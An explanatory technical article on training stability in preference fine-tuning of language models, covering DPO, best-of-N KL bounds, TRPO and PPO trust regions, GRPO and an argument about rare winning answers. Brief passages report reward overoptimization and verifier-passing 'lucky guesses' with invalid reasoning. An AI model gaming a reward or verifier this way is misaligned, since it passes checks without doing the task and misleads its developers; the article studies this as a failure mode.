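# Policy collapse and overfitting in preference fine-tuning of language models, and what trust regions do about them

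## How models are trained on preferred answers, and what can collapse

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt and adjust the model so that the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. In early work, human raters chose the better answer. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers now often use the model itself to generate both answers. They sample many attempts at a problem, mark a correct one as preferred and an incorrect one as rejected, train on the pair, and repeat the process with the updated model.

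This procedure has brought large gains on mathematics benchmarks, but some runs have failed. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, argue that this is partly because of sampling more attempts per problem. With sixteen attempts instead of two, the preferred answer is more often one that the model almost never gives, and learning it takes a bigger change than a stable update should make. They attribute instability over repeated rounds to this and to errors in automatic marking. Papers use the word "collapse" for several different events, so whether this explanation fits a reported failure depends on what failed.

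### One prompt, four answers

Here is a word problem lightly altered from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. A shop sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many does it sell altogether? The answer is 72.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. A complete sampled answer, including its reasoning steps, is called a trajectory, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The policy is the model's distribution over all the trajectories it could produce for a prompt. A real policy covers an astronomical number of trajectories, but suppose for illustration that a policy has only four.

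| Trajectory | Final answer | Reference policy | After some training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve 48, add 24 to 48 | 72 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Multiply 48 by 1.5 | 72 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Halve 48 and stop | 24 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Double 48, add 96 to 48 | 144 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The reference policy is the copy of the model from which developers measure drift. They usually measure it with KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of each trajectory's new probability divided by its old one, taken over trajectories drawn from the new policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the change in the table is about 0.21 nats. Total variation is a simpler measure, the amount of probability that has to move, and here it is 0.30. KL divergence has no upper limit, and it grows quickly when a policy starts giving answers that the reference policy hardly ever gave. Raising a single trajectory's probability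 from one in a thousand to one in two gives a KL divergence of about 2.8 nats.

A verifier is a program or model that judges whether an answer is correct, usually by comparing its final result with a stored one. It would accept the top two rows. It would also accept an answer that reached 72 by computing 48 × 2 − 24, even though that reasoning is invalid. As Yu, Li and Wu (2026) point out in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the verifier checks the final answer but not the steps. An accepted trajectory (the winner) and a rejected one (the loser) form a preference pair.

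### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling means drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. It can work at the moment of use, with no training at all, or it can supply winners to train on. Either way it behaves like a new policy tilted towards high scores, and the literature has a standard formula for its KL divergence from the original:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

That gives about 0.19 nats for N = 2, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. The value grows so slowly that Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), who treated the formula as exact in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, needed 12,500 samples per prompt to reach roughly 8.4 nats.

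In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. It is nearly exact when every answer has its own score and each is so improbable that the N samples contain no repeats. Long answers graded by a reward model (a second network that outputs a numerical score) roughly meet that condition, but answers graded by a right-or-wrong verifier don't, because all correct answers tie. The clip problem, where half the probability sits on correct answers, matches the paper's counterexample of two equally likely outcomes, one scoring 1 and the other 0. However large N becomes, selection can only remove the wrong half, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats. Selection can move the policy further on harder problems. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, the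 same reasoning puts the ceiling at log 100, about 4.6 nats.

All of this compares the model with a selection procedure. Researchers have to measure separately how far the model moves after training on the selected answers.

### From a reward to the DPO loss

Preference fine-tuning usually aims to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, as described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). A larger β penalises divergence more heavily. The KL term is meant to keep the policy near answers on which the reward is accurate, and to stop it from settling on a single high-reward answer.

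The best policy under this objective has a closed form, in which each trajectory's probability is its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In the clip problem, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, β = 1 multiplies each correct trajectory's probability by about 2.7 before rescaling, and the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 73%. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and correct answers get nearly all the probability. In both cases the two correct solutions keep their four-to-one ratio. If a trained model ends up with only one of them, the cause is the training process and its finite samples, not the objective.

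Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, pursues this policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the closed form round, so that an answer's reward becomes β times the log of its new probability over its reference probability, plus a constant for the prompt. They then assume the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The constant cancels, and the loss for a pair with winner w and loser l is

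loss = −log σ( β log [π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log [π(l)/π_ref(l)] )

where π is the policy in training, π_ref the reference policy, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

At the start the two policies are identical, both ratios equal 1, and the loss is log 2. Each gradient step pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, with a weight that shrinks as the gap between the two log ratios grows. The smaller β is, the larger the gap needed to shrink the weight. For the logistic part of the weight to fall from its initial one half to one tenth, the gap must reach about 2.2 nats at β = 1, but about 22 nats at β = 0.1. With a small β, a pair therefore continues to drive updates long after the model has come to favour the winner. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall while the winner becomes less likely, as long as the loser's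 log-probability falls faster.

### One round of iterative DPO

Iterative DPO repeats this training on fresh samples. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, applied it to Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta, with about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. One round goes like this:

1. The current model generates N trajectories for every problem. Pang and colleagues used N = 30. The version that generates the samples is the behaviour policy.
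2. A verifier compares each final answer with the stored one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The developers pair correct trajectories with incorrect ones, here ten pairs per problem. A problem with no incorrect sample drops out. Where no sample was correct, Pang and colleagues put in the human-written solution as the winner; other teams skip the problem.
4. Training starts from the current model and minimises the DPO loss on the pairs, with the current model also serving as the reference policy. Pang and colleagues set β to 0.1 and added a term that directly raises the winner's probability.
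5. The trained model replaces the current one, and the next round begins.

When the verifier only marks answers right or wrong, the "best of N" in step 3 is any correct answer. A larger N helps because it can produce a correct answer to problems on which a few samples would all have failed.

Accuracy on the GSM8K test set rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over the next three. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran six rounds on 8,000 harder problems and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average over five benchmarks from 32.0% to 48.2%. Neither model collapsed, so repeated rounds of preference training do not necessarily cause collapse.

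Fresh samples help. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the behaviour policy was updated to match the model being trained. Their starting model scored 47.4% on Math500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. DPO reached 53.7% using only samples from that starting model, 58.9% when the behaviour policy was updated every 100 steps, and 58.7% when it was updated at every step. The goal of training can also be to move the model towards answers that were initially unlikely. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that fresh sampling and explicitly lowering the probability of bad answers were most useful when the reference policy rarely produced the good ones.

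How far a model can safely move at once is an open question. In step 4, the reference policy moves along with the model, so the penalty restrains drift within a round but doesn't limit the total drift over several rounds. Even within a round, the β penalty sets no hard limit, whereas trust-region methods such as TRPO and PPO try to limit how far each update moves the policy from the one that produced the samples.

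### Four events under one word

Lanchantin and colleagues describe three kinds of breakdown: next-token entropy fell steeply, answers got shorter while validation reward dropped, and some DPO runs suddenly diverged. The wider literature describes four events that need separate names and measurements.

| Event | What happens | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or accuracy collapse | The model stops solving problems it used to solve | Mean reward on sampled training answers; share of held-out problems solved |
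| Entropy collapse | Next-token probabilities pile up on one option | Entropy at each token, averaged over answers from the current model |
| Falling winner probability | The preferred answer becomes less likely | Sum of the log-probabilities of the winner's tokens |
| Narrow overfitting | Certainty grows on training problems or a few solution paths, with no gain on new problems | Training success beside held-out accuracy; pass@k; number of distinct correct paths |

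Few papers define how large a fall in reward counts as collapse. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) does so for reinforcement learning against a verifier, requiring reward to drop below half its value within 50 gradient steps and stay there for at least ten steps in a row. In one run by Yu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%, so the verifier had almost no final answers to check. When a learned reward model does the scoring, the logged reward can instead rise while quality by the true standard gets worse, as Coste and colleagues describe.

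Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a 99-to-1 choice has about 0.06. *What Broke & Why* (2026) logged a run in which average entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, a level at which most next-token choices are nearly certain. Low entropy need not hurt accuracy. Yu and colleagues trained two models with GTPO, a variant of GRPO (itself a PPO variant that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt), and entropy fell close to zero early in training. The models still finished at 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH500, up from 48.6% and 36.0%. The study used one random seed and one model family, but even one such run shows that low entropy does not always mean failure. Reward can also collapse while entropy rises. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* examines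 runs in which entropy rose sharply as reward began to fall.

The probability a model gives to the preferred answer can fall even while reward rises. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a GRPO run in which the likelihood of correct answers first stagnated and then declined while reward kept rising, so the run would have looked healthy from the reward curve alone. Around step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, gradients exploded and training collapsed.

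Narrow overfitting is harder to notice, because the training curve doesn't fall. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes over the same problems. After the fifth pass, its success rate on those problems rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while its accuracy on held-out problems stayed near 72%.

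Some of the damage shows up only when a model gets many tries. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance for one problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a problem with p = 0.01 counts for 1% at k = 1 and for 92% at k = 256. Researchers do not know p. They draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and use the estimator from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021):

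pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the result is averaged over problems. Simply putting c/n in place of p gives too low a figure on average. With two correct answers out of eight and k = 4, the estimator gives 0.79 and the shortcut 0.68. By this measure the two GTPO models did lose something: their pass@64 fell from 92.8% to 85.6% and from 94.8% to 89.6%, even as their single-answer accuracy rose.

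Pass@k still doesn't detect the loss of a solution method if another correct method takes over its probability. If training moved all the probability of the "multiply by 1.5" solution onto the "halve and add" solution, the model would still solve the clip problem 50% of the time and every pass@k would stay the same. Yu and colleagues measure this loss by sorting correct answers by strategy and computing an effective number of strategies, the exponential of the entropy across them. The four-to-one split in the clip problem gives an effective number of 1.65, which would fall to 1 if the model lost one method. In their experiments, the trained models kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of their initial effective number.

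## TRPO and PPO: how limiting each update is meant to keep training stable

Trust-region methods come from reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from the rewards its own actions bring. Researchers developed them on simulated robots and video games before they became standard for language models. They address a problem that arises whenever a policy learns from its own samples. A batch of answers shows how well the current model's choices turn out, given how that model tends to continue after them. Each training step changes the model, so the batch describes it a little less accurately.

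### Why old samples misjudge a new policy

We can see how this happens by treating the clip problem as two successive choices. The reference policy first halves 48 (70% of the time), doubles it (20%) or multiplies it by 1.5 (10%). After halving, it has a 4/7 chance of adding the result to 48, and otherwise it stops too early.

The advantage of a choice is the expected reward after making it minus the expected reward just before. The policy solves the problem 50% of the time overall and 57% of the time after halving, so halving has an advantage of 0.07. Multiplying by 1.5 has an advantage of 0.5 and doubling has −0.5. At the second choice, adding has an advantage of 0.43 and stopping has −0.57.

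In 2002 Sham Kakade and John Langford published an exact formula, the performance difference identity, that compares two policies using these advantages:

J(new) = J(old) + Σ_s d_new(s) Σ_a new(a|s) A_old(s, a)

Here J is a policy's expected reward, s is a state (the prompt and the text so far), a is an action (the next token), d_new(s) is how often the new policy reaches s, and A_old is the advantage under the old policy. In the clip problem, training raised the share of correct answers from 0.50 to 0.80. The identity attributes 0.06 of this gain to the first choice and 0.24 to the second.

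We can't know d_new, which is how often the new policy reaches each state, without sampling from that policy. The surrogate objective uses the old policy's frequencies instead. In the example, the new policy halves 80% of the time, but the surrogate still uses 70%, so it gives too little weight to the better second choice and estimates the new policy's reward as 0.77.

That error is harmless, but the surrogate can also be too high. Suppose an update made the policy always halve, and then add only 48% of the time. The share of correct answers would fall from 50% to 48%, while the surrogate would rise to 50.7%. The surrogate includes the full gain from halving more often, calculated at the old success rate, but weights the loss from the worse second choice by only 70%.

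The error in this example is the change in how often the policy halves multiplied by the change in how often it then adds. If both changes were a tenth as large, the error would be a hundredth as large. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) explains that the surrogate and the true reward have the same value and slope at the old policy. A small enough step that improves the surrogate therefore also improves the true reward, but the slope doesn't show how small the step must be.

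To compute the surrogate from old samples, the trainer multiplies each sampled token's advantage by its probability ratio. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) compares this to estimating the average height at a basketball event from a sample with too many professional players, who must be given less weight. The ratio corrects only for the choice of the current token. Correcting for all the earlier choices too would mean multiplying the ratios along the answer, and 1,000 tokens that had each become 1% more likely would give a weight of about 21,000. A few such answers would dominate the batch. The surrogate avoids these large weights by leaving the earlier choices uncorrected, which causes the error described above.

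### The TRPO bound

Schulman and colleagues put a limit on that error. Let α be the largest total variation between the old and new policies' action probabilities in any state. Then

J(new) ≥ L(new) − [4 A_max γ/(1 − γ)²] × α²

where L is the surrogate objective and A_max the largest advantage in absolute value. The discount factor γ makes a reward one step later count for γ times as much.

If two policies differ by at most α in every state, both can be run on the same random numbers so that they choose differently at most a fraction α of the time. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement and goes wrong only if the policies disagree again after the first has led them to different states. The penalty contains α² because the chance of two disagreements is proportional to α². The factor 1/(1 − γ)² reflects how long the process runs. With γ = 0.99, about 100 future steps matter,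 and this factor is 10,000.

The two sides are equal when the new policy is the same as the old one. So if a trainer finds a policy that raises the right-hand side, the true reward must rise by at least as much. Repeating this would steadily improve the policy if the advantages were known exactly.

In practice the penalty is too large to use. With γ = 0.99, moving 1% of the probability in a single state incurs a penalty of about four times the largest advantage, which would force tiny updates. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) instead maximises the surrogate subject to a fixed limit on KL divergence. In principle, this also limits total variation, because its square is never more than half the KL divergence. TRPO averages the divergence over the old policy's actions, since those are the ones in the batch, and limits its average over states because checking the maximum is impractical.

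The original experiments limited the divergence to 0.01 nats. Even if the divergence stayed within that limit in every state, total variation could reach 0.07 and the theoretical penalty could be nearly 200 times the largest advantage. The guarantee of improvement doesn't cover steps that large. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a bound on how much performance can fall when a method restricts the average divergence.

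TRPO checks each step before accepting it. It works out a direction and a step length from an approximation, then shortens the step until the surrogate objective improves and the measured divergence is within the limit. Schulman and colleagues found that steps taken without this check occasionally ruined performance. TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, while a similar method with a fixed penalty coefficient instead of the limit never learned to hop or walk forwards.

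### The bound for language models

The same bound still underlies new work on language models, such as *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026). But trainers usually reward a complete answer and don't discount, so γ is 1 and the penalty becomes infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version for answers of up to T tokens:

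J(new) − J(old) ≥ L′(new) − 2 R_max T(T − 1) × α²

Here L′ is the surrogate's estimate of the gain, R_max is the largest absolute reward, and α is the largest total variation in next-token probabilities after any prefix of an answer. The factor T(T − 1) comes from counting pairs of positions, because an error requires a change at one token and another at a later token.

This guarantee is very weak for long answers. With a right-or-wrong reward, each position can add at most α to the surrogate gain, so L′ is at most Tα. The penalty is larger than this limit when α exceeds 1/(2(T − 1)). For a 1,000-token answer, the bound therefore doesn't guarantee any improvement if more than about 0.05% of the probability has moved at even one position. For 10,000 tokens, the threshold is about 0.005%. The maximum also includes beginnings of answers that the model would almost never write.

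Real updates are far larger. If every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, a common range in PPO, total variation could still be 0.1. The penalty for 1,000 tokens would then be about 20,000, although the reward can't fall by more than 1.

Qi and colleagues also proved a version without the T² growth. Its penalty is 4 R_max times the total variation summed over the positions of an answer, averaged over the old policy's answers. This penalty is much smaller when an update changes only a few tokens. If R_max is 1 and ten tokens out of 1,000 shift by 0.02 each, the penalty is 0.8, compared with about 800 in the squared version. But the surrogate gain is never more than 2 R_max times the same sum, so the penalty always outweighs it. This version can therefore limit how much worse an update makes the policy, but it can't guarantee an improvement.

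The theory explains why the surrogate becomes less accurate as the policy changes, and why that change should be measured from the behaviour policy. It doesn't give a usable step size for a language model, so trainers rely on experiments to choose one. In a test by Qi and colleagues, training reward collapsed in the runs without a trust region, even at a very low learning rate.

### PPO's clipped objective

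TRPO's constraint requires second-order calculations, which are expensive for large networks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a simpler method that needs only ordinary gradient steps. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples a batch from the current policy, makes several passes over it, and then samples a new one. For each sampled token it maximises

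min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where r is the probability ratio and A the estimated advantage. The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε, and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. With the usual ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Inside the range the two terms are equal and clipping has no effect. Outside it there are four cases:

| Advantage | Ratio | r × A | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the ratio |
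|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 (above) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No push |
| +1 | 0.5 (below) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Push up |
| −1 | 1.5 (above) | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Push down |
| −1 | 0.5 (below) | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No push |

In the top row, training has already made a good token 50% more likely. The objective is 1.2 and would still be 1.2 if the ratio rose to 5, so this token contributes no gradient. In the bottom row, a bad token has already become much less likely, and it contributes no gradient either. In the two middle rows, training has made a good token less likely or a bad one more likely, and the full gradient remains to correct the error.

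The minimum preserves that correction. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried the clipped term alone in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, and it performed extremely badly. Without the minimum, any ratio outside the range lost its gradient, including those that had moved the wrong way.

### Why clipping is not a hard limit

Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's ratio further once it is outside the range, but it doesn't keep the ratio inside. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) points out that every ratio is exactly 1 at the start of each batch, so the first gradient step is the same as it would be without clipping. With a high enough learning rate, that one step can move ratios far outside the range, and PPO, unlike TRPO, doesn't check a step before accepting it.

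A token that has overshot then has no gradient of its own to bring it back, a weakness that *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) sets out to fix. Other tokens can push it further out because they share the network's parameters, and so can momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the next one. Wang and colleagues derived the condition under which a step drives a clipped ratio further out. Across a million samples from their benchmark tasks, the condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. Ratios exceeded 4 on almost all the tasks, although the clipping range ended at 1.2.

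Clipping also applies only to the tokens in the batch, so the probabilities of other tokens can drift, as *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only the first. An update could leave that token at 0.5 and move all of the second token's probability to the third. The only ratio PPO computes would be 1, but the total variation between the old and new policies would be 0.3. TRPO's KL divergence would be infinite, because the second token's probability would fall from 0.3 to 0.

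*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the ratios of all possible tokens stay close to 1, total variation is also small. But PPO computes ratios only for sampled tokens, and even a sampled token's ratio can be huge when little probability has moved. According to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), the clipped objective does not define a formal trust region, though it has some convergence guarantees of another kind.

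### What tests on simulated robots found

Clipping appeared essential in the original PPO experiments. Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and versions with a KL penalty averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. The version with neither averaged −0.39, partly because of a very poor result on one task. They searched for good values of ε and the KL settings but otherwise used the same hyperparameters for every version, so they did not tune the version with neither clipping nor a penalty.

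Engstrom and colleagues did tune it. They had noticed that the standard PPO code contained nine refinements that the PPO paper barely described, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They trained at least 80 agents for each version and compared average rewards:

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with refinements | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO with refinements, no clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |
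| PPO without refinements | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with refinements | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without refinements | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

On all three tasks, PPO scored lower without the refinements than without the clipping. On Humanoid, the unclipped version scored slightly higher than standard PPO. But its updates were still limited, because its best settings used policy learning rates five to eight times lower than standard PPO's and capped the size of the gradient. The experiment is therefore good evidence that clipping can be replaced, but much weaker evidence that large updates are safe.

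The divergence measurements fit this reading. On Humanoid, the well-tuned versions of PPO kept the average KL divergence between successive policies low, even though their largest ratios consistently exceeded the clipping range.

The number of passes over each batch also matters. Sun and colleagues trained PPO on a simulated four-legged robot with a ratio range of 0.9 to 1.1. Ratios went as high as about 4.5 and as low as 0.007, and they moved further outside the range as the number of passes increased. In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025), PPO with ten passes consistently broke the ratio limit, while PPO with one pass stayed within it.

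Sun and colleagues then removed clipping. After each pass, their method measures how far the ratios have moved from 1 on average. If the average exceeds a threshold, it drops the batch and samples a new one. The method clearly outperformed PPO on many control tasks. Wang and colleagues, however, found that clipping does restrain the policy and help stability. They improved on PPO by making the clipping stricter, with a push back towards the old policy once the divergence is too large.

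These results suggest that PPO's stability depends on keeping updates small, and that clipping is one of several ways to do so. The learning rate and the number of passes can matter as much. So when a language-model run with PPO collapses, the clipping range alone isn't enough to work out how far the updates moved the policy. The robot experiments used small networks, often with two layers of 64 units, so their numbers may not carry over to language models.

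### GRPO

PPO normally estimates advantages with a value network, which predicts the eventual reward from the text so far. For language models, this network takes a lot of compute to train and is often inaccurate. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value network. The model samples a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. The original formula also divides by the group's standard deviation, but some later versions omit this step. The objective is otherwise the same as PPO's, so Patel describes GRPO as PPO with a different advantage function.

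If one answer out of sixteen is correct, the average reward is 0.0625, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 0.94 and each wrong answer gets −0.06. If all sixteen are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Each token gets the advantage of its whole answer. In the clip problem, answers that go on to add raise the probability of the step "halve 48", and answers that stop there lower it, although halving is the right first step in both.

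GRPO therefore also pushes hard towards a rare correct answer. Unlike training on a preference pair, it stops pushing a token up once the token's ratio passes 1.2, though some versions raise this limit to slow the loss of entropy. The limit on a whole answer is still loose. If 100 tokens each become 20% more likely, the answer becomes about 80 million times more likely. Most tokens in a typical answer are already close to certain and can't rise that much, but an answer that the model almost never gives must contain some tokens that can.

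### Small steps and total drift

TRPO, PPO and GRPO all measure each step from the policy that generated the current batch. That starting point moves with every new batch, so many small steps can add up to a large change. If a token starts with a probability of one in a thousand and each update raises it by 20%, to the edge of the clipping range, its probability is about one half after 34 updates. None of these updates has a KL divergence above 0.014 nats, and the 34 divergences sum to less than 0.1 nats, but the divergence between the first policy and the last is about 2.7 nats.

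To limit total drift, developers often add a KL penalty that compares the policy with the initial model throughout training. A common method, which Patel describes, is to subtract it from the reward at each token:

R′ = R − β log [π(token)/π_ref(token)]

The reference policy π_ref is the initial model and stays fixed throughout training, whereas the old policy in the clipping ratio changes with every batch. The term subtracted from the reward, averaged over the model's own samples, is β times the KL divergence from π_ref. If a token's probability had risen from 0.001 to 0.5, the reward would fall by 6.2β each time the token appeared, even if the rise had been spread over many batches.

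But this penalty doesn't limit how far a single update can move the model. In this form, trainers calculate it when they score a batch, and it stays fixed during the passes over that batch. If an update goes too far, the penalty doesn't reflect it until the next batch, when the model may already be producing worse answers.

### What β does in DPO

The β in DPO corresponds to this KL penalty. In iterative DPO, where the behaviour policy is often also the reference, β acts on the distance from the policy that produced the samples, but it still doesn't limit the size of a single update. Standard DPO has no clipping and no check on the divergence after a step.

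With a verifier, the same answer wins every time a given pair appears. The DPO loss for such a pair keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser widens, so no finite gap minimises it, whatever β is. With a small β, the gradient also shrinks slowly as the gap widens, whereas PPO stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20%.

The learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the stopping point therefore determine how far a round of DPO moves the model. The loss does not depend on how rare the winner was, so every pair starts with the same weight, whether the reference policy produces the winner half the time or once in a thousand tries.

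## Iterative DPO on best-of-N mathematics answers: the argument about rare trajectories

Rao and colleagues trace the risk from rare winning answers to the number of attempts per problem. More attempts bring harder problems into the training data, and the few accepted answers to those problems more often contain flawed reasoning. They propose PACE (Proximal Alignment via Corrective Exploration), which instead draws only two answers per problem and asks the model for a corrected one when both fail.

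### The baseline: DPO-R1

Rao and colleagues compare PACE with DPO-R1, a form of iterative DPO with a rule-based verifier from Zhang, Yao and colleagues (February 2025). DPO-R1 pairs the highest-scoring of n answers with the lowest-scoring one. Because many answers tie, Rao and colleagues pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random.

The recipe has worked well elsewhere. RLHFlow's model page *Qwen2.5 7B DPO* lists results for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that averaged 30.2% on five benchmarks before training. Iterative DPO raised the average to 47.0%, and PPO raised it to 51.8%. Iterative DPO also reached 51.8% when the developers first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions.

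Rao and colleagues started from three models that had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They ran four rounds on each model, sampling answers to 40,000 problems per round, with N set to 2, 4, 8 or 16. In each round they made two passes over the pairs with β = 0.1.

### How far the policy has to move

Let α be the probability that the reference policy solves a given problem, and η the probability that the trained policy solves it. Suppose we sort all trajectories into two bins, correct and incorrect. The KL divergence between the two policies then splits into two parts. One part measures how much probability moved between the bins, and the other measures how much it shifted among the trajectories inside each bin. The second part can't be negative, so

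KL ≥ η log(η/α) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − α))

This is a case of the data processing inequality, the rule that merging outcomes never increases a divergence. In the clip problem, training raised the share of correct answers from 0.50 to 0.80. The bound is 0.19 nats, and the actual divergence was 0.21. The remaining 0.02 nats came from shifts in probability among the correct answers and among the wrong ones.

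Rao and colleagues connect the bound to the sample count through problems that a smaller N would have missed. If a model first solves a problem on its Nth attempt, its observed success rate is 1/N, so they set α = 1/N. One success is thin evidence about α, so they also derive a version that starts with every success rate equally likely and averages the bound over the rates that fit one success in N attempts. For a target of η = 0.9, the two versions give these values in nats:

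| N | Bound with α = 1/N | Bound averaged over possible α |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 2.18 | 1.88 |
| 64 | 3.42 | 3.06 |

For large N, the first version of the bound is close to η log N minus a constant, so each doubling of N adds about 0.62 nats. This bound applies to the trained model itself if training reaches η, unlike the standard best-of-N formula, which also grows like log N.

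Rao and colleagues conclude that training on data from N = 16 or 64 often requires a larger shift than the optimiser can make stably. They write that the result is "policy collapse or overfitting to specific, narrow reasoning paths". As evidence they cite two earlier papers, both about learned reward models rather than DPO on checked answers.

### What the bound leaves open

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't contain N. If a model solves a problem half the time, raising its success rate to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.37 nats, whether the winner came from two samples or sixteen. The winner is a random correct answer in both cases, so it's no rarer at N = 16 than at N = 2.

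A larger N changes which problems produce a pair. If the model solves a problem with probability α, the chance that N answers include both a correct and an incorrect one is 1 − α^N − (1 − α)^N. For a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, this chance is 18% at N = 2 and 81% at N = 16. The figures are the same for a problem it solves 90% of the time, so more sampling brings in easy problems as well as hard ones, and the easy ones need hardly any shift in the policy. The mix of easy and hard problems depends on how well the model already does on the training set.

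The growth with log N also depends on using the same η for every problem. If training instead multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, as the optimum of the KL-penalised objective does at β = 1, the divergence would be 0.11 nats for a problem with α = 1/2, 0.05 for α = 1/16 and 0.015 for α = 1/64. It would be smallest for the hardest problems because nearly all the probability would stay on wrong answers.

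At β = 0.1, the value Rao and colleagues used, the objective multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The optimal policy would solve all three problems almost every time, with divergences of about 0.7, 2.8 and 4.1 nats. Their assumption of a high, uniform η therefore describes the objective's optimum, though a round of training may stop well short of it.

The bound also gives no threshold above which a shift becomes unsafe. TRPO's limit of 0.01 nats applied to a single action, whereas this bound covers a whole answer. Spread evenly over 300 tokens, 2.18 nats would be about 0.007 nats per token, but most of the shift probably occurs at a few decisive tokens, where the change could be large. A round of DPO also makes the change over many gradient steps, so a large total doesn't show that any one step was too big.

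### Why late answers are more often flawed

The other part of the argument concerns verifier errors. One of the training problems asks for the integer part a of √2 and for 1/b, where b is the decimal part. Llama computed 1/0.414 as about 2.42, then produced strings of unrelated words and ended with "The final answer is: 2.414". That is √2 + 1 to three decimal places, which matches the stored answer. Rao and colleagues call such answers lucky guesses and found many of them at N = 16.

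To see why they become more common, let ε be the probability that the verifier accepts a failed attempt. The share of accepted answers that are false positives is then

(1 − α)ε / [α + (1 − α)ε]

With ε = 0.02, the share of winners that are false is 2% for a problem that the model solves half the time and 23% for one that it solves once in sixteen tries. Drawing more answers to the same problem doesn't change this share. But problems that the model first appears to solve after many attempts tend to have a low α, so a larger share of their winners are false.

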